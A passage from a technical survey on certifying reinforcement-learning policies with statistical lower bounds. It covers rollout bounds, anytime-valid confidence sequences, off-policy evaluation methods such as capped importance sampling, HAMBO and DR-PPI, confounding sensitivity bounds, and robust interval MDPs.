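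The conditional value at risk does depend on those losses. Its bound applies Anderson's construction to only the worst 30% of episodes. At δ = 0.2 and m = 100, the DKW gap g is 0.09, so the minimum return gets 9% of the weight in the bound on the mean but 30% (0.09 / 0.3) in the bound on the conditional value at risk. The difference grows for rarer events. At 95% confidence and τ = 0.99, the value-at-risk bound requires at least 299 rollouts, while the bound on the average of the worst 1% is vacuous with fewer than about 15,000.

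Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on three simulated robots. They estimated the true value of each quantity from 10,000 rollouts, then calculated each bound 1,000 times, using 100 fresh rollouts each time, with δ = 0.2 and τ = 0.7.

| Quantity | What the certificate claims | Needs a known minimum return? | Robot | Tightness with 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average over all episodes is at least L | yes | Ant | somewhat loose |
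| Value at risk | At least 70% of episodes return L or more | no | HalfCheetah | quite tight |
| Conditional value at risk | The worst 30% of episodes average at least L | yes | Swimmer | somewhat loose |
| Failure probability | At most a stated fraction of episodes fail | no | Ant | quite tight |

All four bounds held at least 80% of the time, as the theory requires. The bounds on the first three quantities were also tighter than the earlier bounds Vincent and colleagues compared them with. But the experiment covered only a narrow case, in which each "policy" was a fixed sequence of 20 actions, the robots' dynamics were deterministic, and only the starting position varied. The theorems also apply to neural-network policies and noisy dynamics, but the bounds may not be as tight there.

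The same bounds give a pass-or-fail test. Vincent and colleagues required the Ant's body to stay within a set height range in at least 70% of episodes. They tested 20 random action sequences on 10 rollouts each and repeated this 1,000 times. Sequences that missed the requirement passed less than 20% of the time, in line with δ = 0.2. The test does not limit how often policies that meet the requirement are rejected. With 10 rollouts, a policy passes only if it leaves the height range in at most one of them, so a policy that stays within the range in 90% of episodes is rejected 26% of the time.

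### Certificates for policies that nobody can inspect

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) apply rollout bounds to policies that a vendor supplies as a sealed program or a remote service. The customer can send observations and receive actions but cannot see the network or how the vendor trained it. They tested the method on policies they trained for three simulated tasks with safety limits. In one, a four-legged robot must keep to a speed limit, and in the other two, a point robot and a car must reach goals while avoiding hazards. For each task, they used two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and a "Lagrangian" version of each that penalises unsafe behaviour during training.

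GS and colleagues ran 10,000 rollouts for every combination of policy and perturbation. The perturbations were noise in the observations and actions and, for the car, changes in mass and friction, delayed actions and altered layouts. An episode counted as a failure if the policy missed its goal or exceeded its safety budget. A policy passed if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. They divided the permitted error rate equally among the 9 to 15 perturbation settings in each group, so that the bounds for a group hold jointly with 90% confidence.

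Without perturbations, only two of the 12 policies passed, both trained with the Lagrangian version of TRPO. Counting both kinds of failure together made a large difference. For example, the PPO policy for the car reached its goal in every episode but exceeded its safety budget in 19.5% of them.

Narrowly failing the test means little, as the car's Lagrangian TRPO policy shows. It failed 4.60% of episodes, and its upper bound of 5.10% was slightly too high to pass. A 90% bound for this setting alone would have been 4.88%, which is low enough. With slight noise added to its actions, the same policy failed 4.44% of episodes and passed with a bound of 4.93%. The change in its failure rate is smaller than the chance variation between two sets of 10,000 rollouts, so there is no reason to think the noise helped.

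Each certificate covers only the type and level of perturbation in its rollouts. The four-legged robot's Lagrangian TRPO policy failed 3.1% of episodes and passed under bounded observation noise of size 0.06, but it failed 92% of episodes under Gaussian observation noise of a nominally similar size, 0.05.

GS and colleagues also certify average reward, using Hoeffding's inequality. The PPO policy for the point robot had a mean reward of 26.45 under slight action noise, but its certified lower bound was −273.54. A margin of 300 after 10,000 rollouts implies an assumed return range of 20,000. The margin is the same for the four-legged robot, but it matters less because the mean reward is 2,863 and the certified lower bound is 2,563.

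More testing is impractical for the point robot, because reducing the margin to 10 would take nine million rollouts. Proving that the returns fall in a narrower range would help more, since a range of 100 would reduce the margin to 1.5. An empirical Bernstein bound would also help. If the returns had a standard deviation of 10, its margin would be about 25 even with the range of 20,000. GS and colleagues describe the Hoeffding bound as the minimum reward the agent would receive, but it is a lower bound only on the average reward.

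### Stopping when the result looks good

A decision often requires fewer than ten thousand rollouts. GS and colleagues calculate the smallest number of rollouts needed to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, given the number of failures observed.

| Failures observed | Rollouts needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
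| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

With the Clopper–Pearson bound, each row of the table is valid only if the engineer fixed that number of rollouts in advance. It is therefore a mistake to start with a few rollouts and add more while certification still looks feasible.

Suppose a policy's failure rate is exactly 5%. An engineer stops after 45 rollouts if none have failed. Otherwise, the engineer continues to 77 and stops there if only one has failed, and so on. The chance of a false certificate is 9.9% at the first check. The checks at 77, 105 and 132 rollouts add 4.6, 3.1 and 2.3 percentage points, for a total of about 20%, twice the permitted rate. The total grows because each check is another opportunity for a lucky result, and the engineer stops at the first one. If the engineer recalculates a fixed-sample bound after every rollout, with no limit on the number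 of rollouts, the bound will eventually exceed the true J with probability 1.

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … that are all correct together with the stated probability:

Pr[ L_m ≤ J for every m ] ≥ 1 − δ

With a confidence sequence, the engineer can check the bound after every rollout and stop at any time, for any reason. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) traces the idea to Hoeffding, Darling and Robbins, and Lai. More recent versions derive the bounds from a betting game.

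We can test whether J could be as low as some value c with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on successes at odds that would be fair if J were exactly c. A gambler who believes in a success rate q higher than c can bet so that each success multiplies the money by q/c and each failure multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − c). If J is c or lower, the game is at best fair, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the money reaches 10 units at any point, we can therefore rule out J being c or lower with 90% confidence.

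The gambler's beliefs determine how quickly this happens. Certifying a failure rate below 5% means setting c to 0.95. A gambler who is certain that the policy never fails (q = 1) reaches 10 units after 45 straight successes, the same number that the fixed-sample bound requires, but loses everything at the first failure. A gambler who divides the first unit evenly among all values of q from 0.95 to 1 needs 71 straight successes but can recover from failures.

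If the game is repeated for every value of c, the lowest value that the gambler has not ruled out is a lower bound on J. For 90 successes in 100 rollouts at 95% confidence, a gambler who spreads the money evenly over all q above c gets a bound of 0.795. Clopper–Pearson gives 0.836, so the freedom to stop at any time lowers the bound by about 0.04. The betting bound is still higher than Hoeffding's bound of 0.778, which does not allow early stopping.

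For graded returns between 0 and 1, each rollout multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(X − c), where X is the return and λ is the stake, which the gambler chooses between 0 and 1/c before seeing X. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), develop strategies for setting the stake. In their test on draws from a skewed distribution (mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.07), the betting bounds were tighter than the alternatives, both as confidence sequences and as bounds for a fixed sample, because the stakes adapt to the data's small variance and asymmetry. Betting can therefore be worthwhile even for an engineer who doesn't plan to stop early.

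Li, Li and Dai (2023) point out in *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* that a confidence sequence is also an ordinary confidence interval at any fixed sample size. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* gives a method for computing confidence sequences that, for success-or-failure data, takes the same short time after every rollout. For graded returns, the time for each update grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far.

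### Rollouts of tasks that never end

Some tasks have no natural end, so every rollout stops before its full return is known. Schnitzer and colleagues show that the bounds remain valid if observing more of a rollout can never lower its score. Discounted return has this property when no reward is negative. The return up to step h is then at most the full return in every rollout, so a lower bound on the average return up to step h is also a lower bound on J.

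Stopping a run early makes the bound looser, but discounting limits how much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards missed by stopping after h steps would add at most γʰ/(1 − γ) to the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, that is 36.6 out of a possible 100 after 100 steps, and 1.8 after 400.

When the total number of simulated steps is limited, longer rollouts mean fewer rollouts. Suppose a policy earns 0.8 at every step, so J is 80, and the engineer can simulate 50,000 steps. Five hundred rollouts of 100 steps give a 95% Hoeffding bound of 47.2, and 125 rollouts of 400 steps give 67.8. The longer rollouts give a higher bound because they miss much less of the return, which outweighs their wider margin (10.7 against 3.5).

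The argument fails if rewards can be negative, because a robot that has done well for 400 steps may crash at step 401. If no reward is below −r, the engineer can still get a valid bound by subtracting the worst possible remainder, rγʰ/(1 − γ).

Schnitzer and colleagues' condition also covers undiscounted goals such as reaching a target at any time. If rollouts are cut off after h steps, counting those that haven't reached the target as failures can only lower the success rate. But if the requirement is never to fall over, a robot still upright after h steps may fall later, so the fraction of truncated rollouts without a fall overestimates the probability of staying upright forever. A lower bound calculated from that fraction covers only the first h steps.

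## Bounds from data collected by other policies

Rollout bounds require running the policy, which can be dangerous or expensive if the policy is new, but logs from an older policy often exist. Off-policy evaluation uses trajectories from the behaviour policy π_b to estimate the expected return of the evaluation policy π_e. An engineer can use a lower bound calculated this way to check whether a policy is good enough before anyone runs it.

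### Reweighting logged returns

Importance sampling corrects for the different probabilities with which two policies produce the same trajectory. The probability of a trajectory τ is the product of its starting-state, action, transition and reward probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so the others cancel in the ratio:

w(τ) = Pr(τ | π_e) / Pr(τ | π_b) = Π_t π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

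The engineer can calculate this weight from the two policies alone, without a model of the environment. If R(τ) is the return of a logged trajectory, its importance-weighted return is X = w(τ)R(τ). The average of X over trajectories from π_b is

E_b[X] = Σ_τ Pr(τ | π_b) × [ Pr(τ | π_e) / Pr(τ | π_b) ] × R(τ) = Σ_τ Pr(τ | π_e) R(τ) = J(π_e)

so X is an unbiased estimate of J(π_e). In the fork example, where π_b turns right in 1% of episodes and π_e always does, trajectories that turn right get a weight of 100 and the rest get 0.

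The proof assumes that π_b has some chance of taking any action that π_e might take. Otherwise, the sum omits some of π_e's trajectories. Thomas shows that when returns are between 0 and 1, this omission can only lower the average of X, so a lower bound on that average is still a lower bound on J(π_e).

Long episodes cause a more serious problem. Suppose again that the behaviour policy tosses a coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, and that π_e is deterministic and always earns a return of 0.8. On average, one logged trajectory in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) matches π_e's actions and gets a weight of 2²⁰, while all the others get a weight of 0.

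With 100,000 trajectories, there is a 91% chance that none match and the estimate is 0. If one matches, the estimate is 8.4, although no return can exceed 1. These errors average out over many data sets, but a single data set gives almost no information. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 268 million trajectories.

In this example the estimate is usually too low, which is safe for a lower bound. If returns can be negative, the estimate can be too high instead. If π_e always earned −1, for instance, the estimate would still be 0 in 91% of data sets. Engineers therefore rescale returns so that the minimum is 0 before applying the weights.

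Importance sampling works better when the policies are more alike or episodes are shorter. Thomas tested it on a small gridworld with four actions and up to 100 steps, using 500,000 trajectories from a policy that chose actions at random. The weighted returns averaged 0.900, which matched the evaluation policy's true expected return to three decimal places. About 70% of them were close to 0, and the largest was 68.3.

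An accurate estimate can still give a useless bound. Thomas could rule out in advance only weighted returns above 8.9 × 10⁵⁹. With that range, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts about 1.5 × 10⁵⁷ from the estimate to get the lower bound.

### Capping the weighted returns

High-confidence off-policy evaluation, the method of Thomas and colleagues, removes this dependence on the largest possible weight. It takes four steps:

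1. Calculate the importance-weighted return X_i of every logged trajectory, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Set aside a random 1/20 of the trajectories and use them to choose a cap c.
3. Replace each remaining X_i with Y_i = min(X_i, c).
4. Apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to the Y_i, which all lie between 0 and c.

The range is now c instead of the largest possible weighted return, so the inequality's last term is 7c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ), where n is the number of trajectories that remain after step 2.

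Capping, like clipping high returns, can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean capped return is also a lower bound on J(π_e). An upper bound on the mean capped return, however, could fall below J(π_e).

A high cap leaves a wide range and makes the last term large, while a low cap discards too much of the return. Thomas and colleagues use the mean and variance of the set-aside trajectories to predict the bound for each possible cap and choose the cap with the highest predicted bound. The inequality holds only if the cap is chosen independently of the data in the formula.

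The capped method produced the highest of the four mountain-car bounds given earlier. All four came from the same 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps, whose average weighted return was 0.191.

| Method | 95% lower bound | What determines the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 | the chosen cap, about 100 at its best |
| Anderson | 0.055 | the highest observed values |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | the largest possible value, divided by n |
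| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | the largest possible value, divided by √n |

The largest possible weighted return was more than a billion, but the largest in the data was about 316. Anderson's bound does not depend on the possible maximum, but at this sample size it replaces the largest 0.39% of observed values with 0. The drop from the estimate of 0.191 to the bound of 0.055 implies that these trajectories, about 387 of the 100,000, supplied 71% of the estimate. Capping the weighted returns at 100 keeps most of their contribution and reduces the last term of the formula to only 0.009.

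The capped bound also works for data from several behaviour policies, whereas Anderson's inequality requires all trajectories to come from the same distribution. An engineer can choose a required return in advance and solve the formula for the confidence that J(π_e) exceeds it.

Capping cannot help if the two policies almost never produce the same trajectories. In the coin-tossing example, a cap of 100 reduces the average weighted return to about 100 / 1,048,576, or 0.0001, so the bound is valid but practically vacuous. In the mountain-car test, Thomas and colleagues obtained the evaluation policy by adjusting the behaviour policy, so the two were similar.

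They also tested the method on online advertising, using a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The policy chose between two groups of advertisements 20 times per user, based on 31 features of the user, and received a reward of 1 for each click. When the choices were random, users clicked on about 0.38% of steps.

Using 100,000 trajectories, Thomas reports a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's click rate, which was actually 0.004957 in the simulator. The bound exceeded the existing policy's observed rate of 0.00432, so the logs supported switching to the new policy without running it first. The bound implied an improvement of only 3.5%, compared with a true improvement of about 15%. These comparisons assume that the existing policy's observed rate is exact.

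### Estimators with smaller weights

The advertising result used a variant of per-decision importance sampling. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the weight on each reward needs to include only the actions up to that step:

X = Σ_t γᵗ r_t × Π_{i ≤ t} π_e(a_i | s_i) / π_b(a_i | s_i)

This estimate is also unbiased. In the coin-tossing example, suppose the policy earns its 0.8 as 20 rewards of 0.04. Of 100,000 trajectories, about 24 match the policy's first 12 actions. If an engineer decides in advance to count only the first 12 rewards, which total 0.48, the 95% empirical Bernstein bound is typically about 0.40. The bound remains valid without the later rewards because they cannot be negative. Weighting whole trajectories usually gives no useful bound.

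In Thomas's gridworld, the per-decision estimates from single trajectories ranged from 0.80 to 1.60, compared with 0 to 68.3 for whole-trajectory weighting. But most rewards there were −1, and a large weight on a negative reward could in theory produce an estimate as low as −10⁵⁸. Bounds on the mean need a known minimum, and one this low makes them useless. Thomas's variant subtracts the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting and adds the total back afterwards. This raises the minimum to 0 but also increases the largest observed value to 60.5, so most of the reduction in spread is lost.

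Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

Σ_i w_i R_i / Σ_i w_i

The result always lies between 0 and 1 and usually varies much less. It is biased, but the bias disappears as the amount of data grows. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is the logged return, whose average is the behaviour policy's expected return. Thomas warns that if π_e is worse than the best behaviour policy, a bound from this estimator may in effect be a lower bound on the best behaviour policy's performance, which is dangerous because it makes a bad new policy look as good as the old one.

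A doubly robust estimator combines importance weights with a model of the returns. Let Q̂(s, a) be the model's estimate of the return after action a in state s, V̂(s) its average over π_e's actions, and w_t the per-decision weight. Each trajectory gives

V̂(s₀) + Σ_t γᵗ w_t [ r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

The first term is the model's prediction, and the sum corrects it using the logged rewards. The estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the model is correct. Suppose π_e always takes one action, π_b takes it 10% of the time, and the action succeeds 80% of the time. If the model predicts 70%, the doubly robust estimate from one logged decision still averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 1.30, compared with 2.71 for importance sampling. The same precision therefore takes about a quarter as much data. If the log wrongly recorded the 10% as 20%, importance sampling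 would average 0.4, but the doubly robust estimate with a perfect model would still average 0.8.

The correction can be negative, however. In this example, a failure with weight 10 gives 0.7 − 10 × 0.7 = −6.3. Over many steps the minimum can become as extreme as the maximum, so capping only the high values no longer gives a narrow range. Engineers therefore usually compute intervals with a normal approximation or a bootstrap, whose error rates are only approximately correct.

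State-distribution estimators avoid multiplying ratios over time. They weight each logged reward by how often π_e would visit its state and action, relative to how often the data contain them:

J(π_e) = E_data[ r(s, a) × d_e(s, a) / d_b(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

Here d_e and d_b are discounted visit frequencies. The largest ratio d_e/d_b is the concentrability coefficient C. If the state in the coin-tossing example is only the step number, π_e's action appears in half of the logged steps and every ratio is 2 or 0. This advantage disappears if each sequence of actions leads to a different state.

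Unlike importance weights, these ratios depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so the engineer has to estimate them. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues argue in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation* that the resulting error is hard to quantify, which makes the estimators poorly suited to lower bounds. According to their review, Kallus and Uehara (2020) and Shi and co-authors (2021) provide intervals that are valid only in the limit of large data. Feng and co-authors derive finite-sample results, but only by assuming that Q belongs to a particular class of smooth functions.

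### Lower bounds from a learned model

Another approach is to learn a model of the environment from the logs and run π_e inside it. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) use a bootstrap to turn this into a lower bound. They resample the logged trajectories many times, fit a model to each sample and calculate π_e's expected return in each model. The bound is a low percentile of these returns. They accept an approximate guarantee because exact importance-sampling bounds need so much data. Resampling shows how much the model varies between data sets, but it doesn't reveal errors that every model shares, such as those from assuming linear dynamics in a nonlinear environment.

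HAMBO, the method of Rothfuss and colleagues, instead assumes the worst case within the model's uncertainty. For each state s and action a, the model predicts the next state, μ(s, a), and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, σ(s, a). The method requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average next state lies within βσ(s, a) of μ(s, a) in every coordinate, for all states and actions simultaneously.

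An adversary η then chooses a point in this range at each step:

s_{t+1} = μ(s_t, a_t) + β η(s_t, a_t) σ(s_t, a_t) + noise, with each coordinate of η between −1 and 1

The lower bound is the expected return of π_e against the most damaging adversary. If the model is calibrated, the adversary can choose the real environment, so the bound cannot exceed the true expected return J(π_e).

Rothfuss and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that crosses a plane from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) and must avoid a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The behaviour policy detours through (0, 1.6). The evaluation policy detours through (0, 1.1), which takes it about 0.04 inside the circle. A model trained on 50 transitions predicted a path just outside the circle and so rated the policy safe. The adversary could push the path into the circle while staying within the model's uncertainty, so HAMBO correctly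 rated the policy unsafe.

The bound is looser for longer episodes because the adversary's changes accumulate. An adversary that can shift the agent's position by 0.01 per step can move it by 0.2 over 20 steps, or by 0.57 if the dynamics also amplify every deviation by 10% per step. Rothfuss and colleagues derive a worst-case gap that grows exponentially with episode length.

HAMBO does not need the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which are rarely available when people made the decisions. Its guarantee also holds in states that the data do not cover, but only if the model's uncertainty estimates are calibrated there too. For Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions, Rothfuss and colleagues prove calibration by assuming a limit on how irregular the true dynamics can be. The guarantee then depends on this assumption about unobserved states instead of on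 coverage.

No such proof covers the neural-network versions. These use a group of networks and measure the model's uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, with a correction based on held-out data. In the first version, the adversary chooses a point in the uncertainty range. In the second, it chooses which network makes the prediction at each step, and in the third, it chooses one network for the whole episode. Rothfuss and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find the adversary in the first two versions. If that search misses the most damaging adversary, the result is too high and may not be a lower bound.

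All three versions were tested on simulated Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah tasks. The data came from mediocre policies, and the evaluation policy was usually one of the best from the same training run. In every run, all three gave values below the true expected return, while models without an adversary often overestimated it, especially on Hopper. More data generally tightened the bounds. Choosing one network per episode worked better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the continuous adversary gave the tightest bounds on Pendulum. When Pendulum episodes lasted 400 steps, both versions that choose between networks gave bounds too low to fit on the chart.

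Each setting had only five runs, too few to check a 95% guarantee. Even five successes in five runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

### Adding synthetic trajectories

Generative models can produce many synthetic trajectories under π_e. Treating these as real data is dangerous because a larger sample does not remove the model's errors. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that use real data to correct for those errors.

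DR-PPI estimates the policy's average performance over all starting states. It trains a generative model on half of the n logged trajectories and corrects it with the other half:

Ĵ = average synthetic return + (2/n) Σ_j [ w_j R_j − average synthetic return from the same starting state as j ]

Any consistent error in the model is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels on average. The method then swaps the halves, averages the two estimates and calculates an interval from the normal approximation. The interval's coverage is guaranteed only as the amounts of real and synthetic data grow without limit.

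Mandyam and colleagues tested DR-PPI on an inventory simulator, a sepsis-treatment simulator, HalfCheetah and hospital records of potassium treatment from the MIMIC-IV database. The table compares the widths of DR-PPI's 95% intervals with those of bootstrap intervals from ordinary importance sampling and from importance sampling on a simple mixture of real and synthetic data.

| Test | Value to estimate | Importance sampling | DR-PPI | Real and synthetic data mixed |
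|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −428.5 | 1,982 | 1,918 | 50 (misses the value) |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 0.007 (misses the value) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 272 | 282 | 142 (misses the value) |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.746 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.007 (misses the value) |

The mixed data gave narrow intervals, none of which contained the true value. DR-PPI's intervals contained it in all four tests, but they were narrower than importance sampling's in only two, and by just 3% for the inventory task. The synthetic data cannot remove the variation in w_j, which is often the largest source of error. DR-PPI's inventory interval is also too wide to be of much use. If it were centred on the true value, it would run from about −1,388 to 531.

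Mandyam and colleagues recommend calculating both intervals and using the narrower one, but choosing between them after seeing the results could raise the error rate from 5% to as much as 10%.

Their other method, CP-Gen, estimates performance from one starting state, such as a patient's current condition. It pairs real trajectories with synthetic ones from the same starting state and records the differences in return. Conformal prediction, a technique that uses past errors to set a range for the next one, then gives a range that should contain 95% of such differences under π_e. CP-Gen adds this range to the average synthetic return. Exact matches are rare in continuous environments, so CP-Gen calculates the weights by pooling trajectories with similar starting states and differences. The guaranteed coverage falls below 95% by an amount that depends on how similar the pooled trajectories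 must be and how much data there is.

The theorem behind CP-Gen concerns the difference for a single new trajectory, but the stated goal is an interval for the expected return. The two can differ, as with the policy that usually earns 1 but loses 1,000 once in 1,000 episodes. If the generative model never produces the loss, the difference is 0 in 99.9% of pairs, so a 95% band can consist of 0 alone. CP-Gen would then give an expected return of 1, although the true value is about 0.

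In repeated tests, CP-Gen's 95% intervals contained the expected return 98% of the time for inventory, 92% for sepsis and HalfCheetah, and 94% for MIMIC-IV. DR-PPI's rates were 96% to 98%. Mandyam and colleagues attribute CP-Gen's lower rates to its approximate weights, but each task was repeated only 25 or 50 times, so those rates are also consistent with a true rate of 95%.

The methods in this section need different information from the logs and offer different guarantees.

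| Method | Needs π_b's action probabilities? | Guarantee with a finite amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Capped importance sampling (Thomas and colleagues) | yes | valid at the stated confidence |
| Weighted importance sampling with a bootstrap | yes | approximate |
| Doubly robust with a normal approximation | yes | approximate |
| State-distribution estimators | often no | approximate, or valid under assumptions about Q |
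| Bootstrapped models (Hanna and colleagues) | no | approximate |
| HAMBO (Rothfuss and colleagues) | no | valid if the model is calibrated and the search finds the worst adversary |
| DR-PPI (Mandyam and colleagues) | yes | approximate |
| CP-Gen (Mandyam and colleagues) | yes | covers differences for single trajectories, with some loss of confidence |

### When the log omits the reasons for actions

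If nobody recorded the behaviour policy's action probabilities, the engineer has to estimate them. In the inventory simulator, the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. When Mandyam and colleagues changed ten of these probabilities by 0.02 in their calculations, coverage fell from 96% to 82% for DR-PPI and from 98% to 84% for CP-Gen.

More data can correct this kind of error, but not the error from an unrecorded cause that affects both the action and the outcome. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists usually face this problem because they work with records of people's choices, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers have traditionally controlled how they generate their data. A causal conclusion from logs requires sequential exchangeability, which means that, given the recorded history, the choice of action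 is independent of the outcomes that would follow each possible action.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild illness and half a severe one, but the log does not record which. Doctors give a drug to 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe patients. With the drug, 90% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients recover. A policy that gives the drug to everyone therefore has a recovery rate of 70%.

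In the log, half of all patients receive the drug, so each of them gets a weight of 2. These treated patients have a recovery rate of 0.82, and 80% of them have the mild illness. The importance-sampling estimate is therefore 0.82 on average. With 10,000 patients, a typical 95% lower bound is about 0.81, well above the true value. As the number of patients grows, the bound approaches 0.82 and becomes more likely to exceed the true value.

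The proof that importance sampling is unbiased fails here because the doctors' decisions depended on severity as well as on the recorded state. The correct weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for mild patients and 1/0.2 = 5 for severe ones, which would give an estimate of 0.70. A model trained on the log would also predict a recovery rate of 0.82 with the drug, so doubly robust estimation and DR-PPI do not solve the problem, and HAMBO's calibration assumption may be false.

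A sensitivity bound asks how low the policy's value could be if hidden causes had a limited effect on the logged actions. In the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, the engineer chooses a number Γ of at least 1. The model assumes that knowing the hidden cause would multiply or divide the odds of the logged action by at most Γ. If e is the action's probability given only the recorded state, the correct weight for a policy that always takes that action lies between

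1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ  and  1 + Γ(1/e − 1)

The engineer then finds the weights in this range that give the lowest value while averaging 1 over all patients (patients who did not receive the drug have weight 0). This gives less weight to patients who recovered and more to those who did not.

| Γ | Possible weights | Lower bound with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden causes) | 2 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.73 |
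| 4 | 1.25 to 5 | 0.55 |
| no limit | 1 or more | 0.41 |

The true effect of severity corresponds to Γ = 4, because the odds of receiving the drug are 4 for mild patients, 1/4 for severe patients and 1 overall. The bound at Γ = 4 is 0.55, which is valid but well below the true recovery rate of 0.70. The bound at Γ = 2 is too high because severity affects treatment more than that limit allows. With no limit on Γ, the bound is the fraction of all patients who received the drug and recovered, which assumes that no one else would have recovered with it. With a finite log, the engineer must also subtract a margin for sampling error.

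The logged data do not determine Γ. One way to choose a plausible value is to leave out a recorded variable, such as age, and see how much the estimated odds of treatment depend on it. This is only a guide, since the hidden cause may affect treatment more than any recorded variable does.

The MIMIC-IV test does not rule out this problem. Mandyam and colleagues used patients on lower potassium doses as the behaviour data and patients on higher doses as the target. If doctors chose doses for reasons missing from the records, an interval that contains the higher-dose group's average outcome may not contain the average outcome the lower-dose patients would have had at higher doses.

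Even weak hidden causes can have a large effect over many decisions. With two equally likely actions and Γ = 1.1, the smallest possible weight at each step is 1.91 instead of 2. After 20 steps, the weight on a matching trajectory could be as low as 39% of its nominal value. Using this lowest weight for every matching trajectory would reduce an estimate of 0.8 to 0.32, or to 0.02 with Γ = 1.5. If software selects actions at random, using only recorded inputs and known probabilities, Γ is 1 by design and this reduction does not occur.

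## Bounds from a model with worst-case transition probabilities

HAMBO gets a lower bound by assuming the worst outcomes within a learned model's uncertainty, but the bound is valid only if the model's uncertainty estimates are calibrated. In an environment with a finite number of states, an engineer can meet that condition by counting transitions and calculating a confidence interval for each transition probability. These intervals define an interval MDP, which gives a range for each probability instead of a single value. The policy's expected return under the worst probabilities in those ranges is a lower bound on J.

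### From counts to a lower bound

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, follow the standard procedure:

1. For each state s and action a, divide the number of times a led to each next state s′ by the number of times the agent took a in s. This estimates P(s′|s, a).
2. Divide the permitted error rate δ equally among the n unknown transition probabilities.
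3. Calculate a confidence interval for each probability at level 1 − δ/n.
4. Calculate the expected return of π under the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

Each interval misses the true probability at most a fraction δ/n of the time, so the chance that at least one misses is at most δ. If none misses, the true MDP is one of the candidates in step 4, so the lowest return among the candidates cannot exceed the true J.

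Dividing δ among many transitions widens the Hoeffding intervals surprisingly little. One of the paper's test problems is a drone model with 86,912 transitions, and dividing δ = 0.05 among all of them makes each interval only about twice as wide as a single 95% interval.

The type of interval also matters. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals because they are typically tighter than Hoeffding's. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker use the Wilson score interval, which is also tighter than Hoeffding's. But the Wilson interval relies on a normal approximation, so Clopper–Pearson is safer when the confidence level has to be exact.

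The data can come from any policy, and the engineer does not need to know that policy's action probabilities. The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, or the estimates will be biased. If the data never include action a in state s, the interval for the probability of each possible next state runs from 0 to 1, and the calculation assumes that taking a in s always leads to the worst possible next state.

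If an episode can return to the same state, the number of trials there may depend on their outcomes, but a Clopper–Pearson interval assumes a fixed number. The engineer can solve this by choosing a number of visits in advance, using only that many, and treating any state-action pair with fewer visits as unvisited.

### Finding the worst probabilities

Let U be the uncertainty set, which contains every combination of transition probabilities that the intervals allow. For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

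V(s) = min_{P∈U} Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum in front. The lower bound on J is the average of V over the starting states.

To solve the equation, the engineer starts with a guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side to get a new V, and repeats. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99 and an initial error of 100, 688 passes are enough to reduce the error below 0.1. If no reward is negative and the initial guess is 0, V rises towards the solution from below, so the bound is valid even if the engineer stops early.

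Each pass has to find the worst distribution over next states. For intervals, this takes only a sort:

1. Give every next state the lowest probability in its interval.
2. Sort the next states from worst to best by r + γV.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state up to the top of its interval before moving to the next.

| Next state | r + γV | Estimate | Interval | Worst case |
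|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Best | 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |

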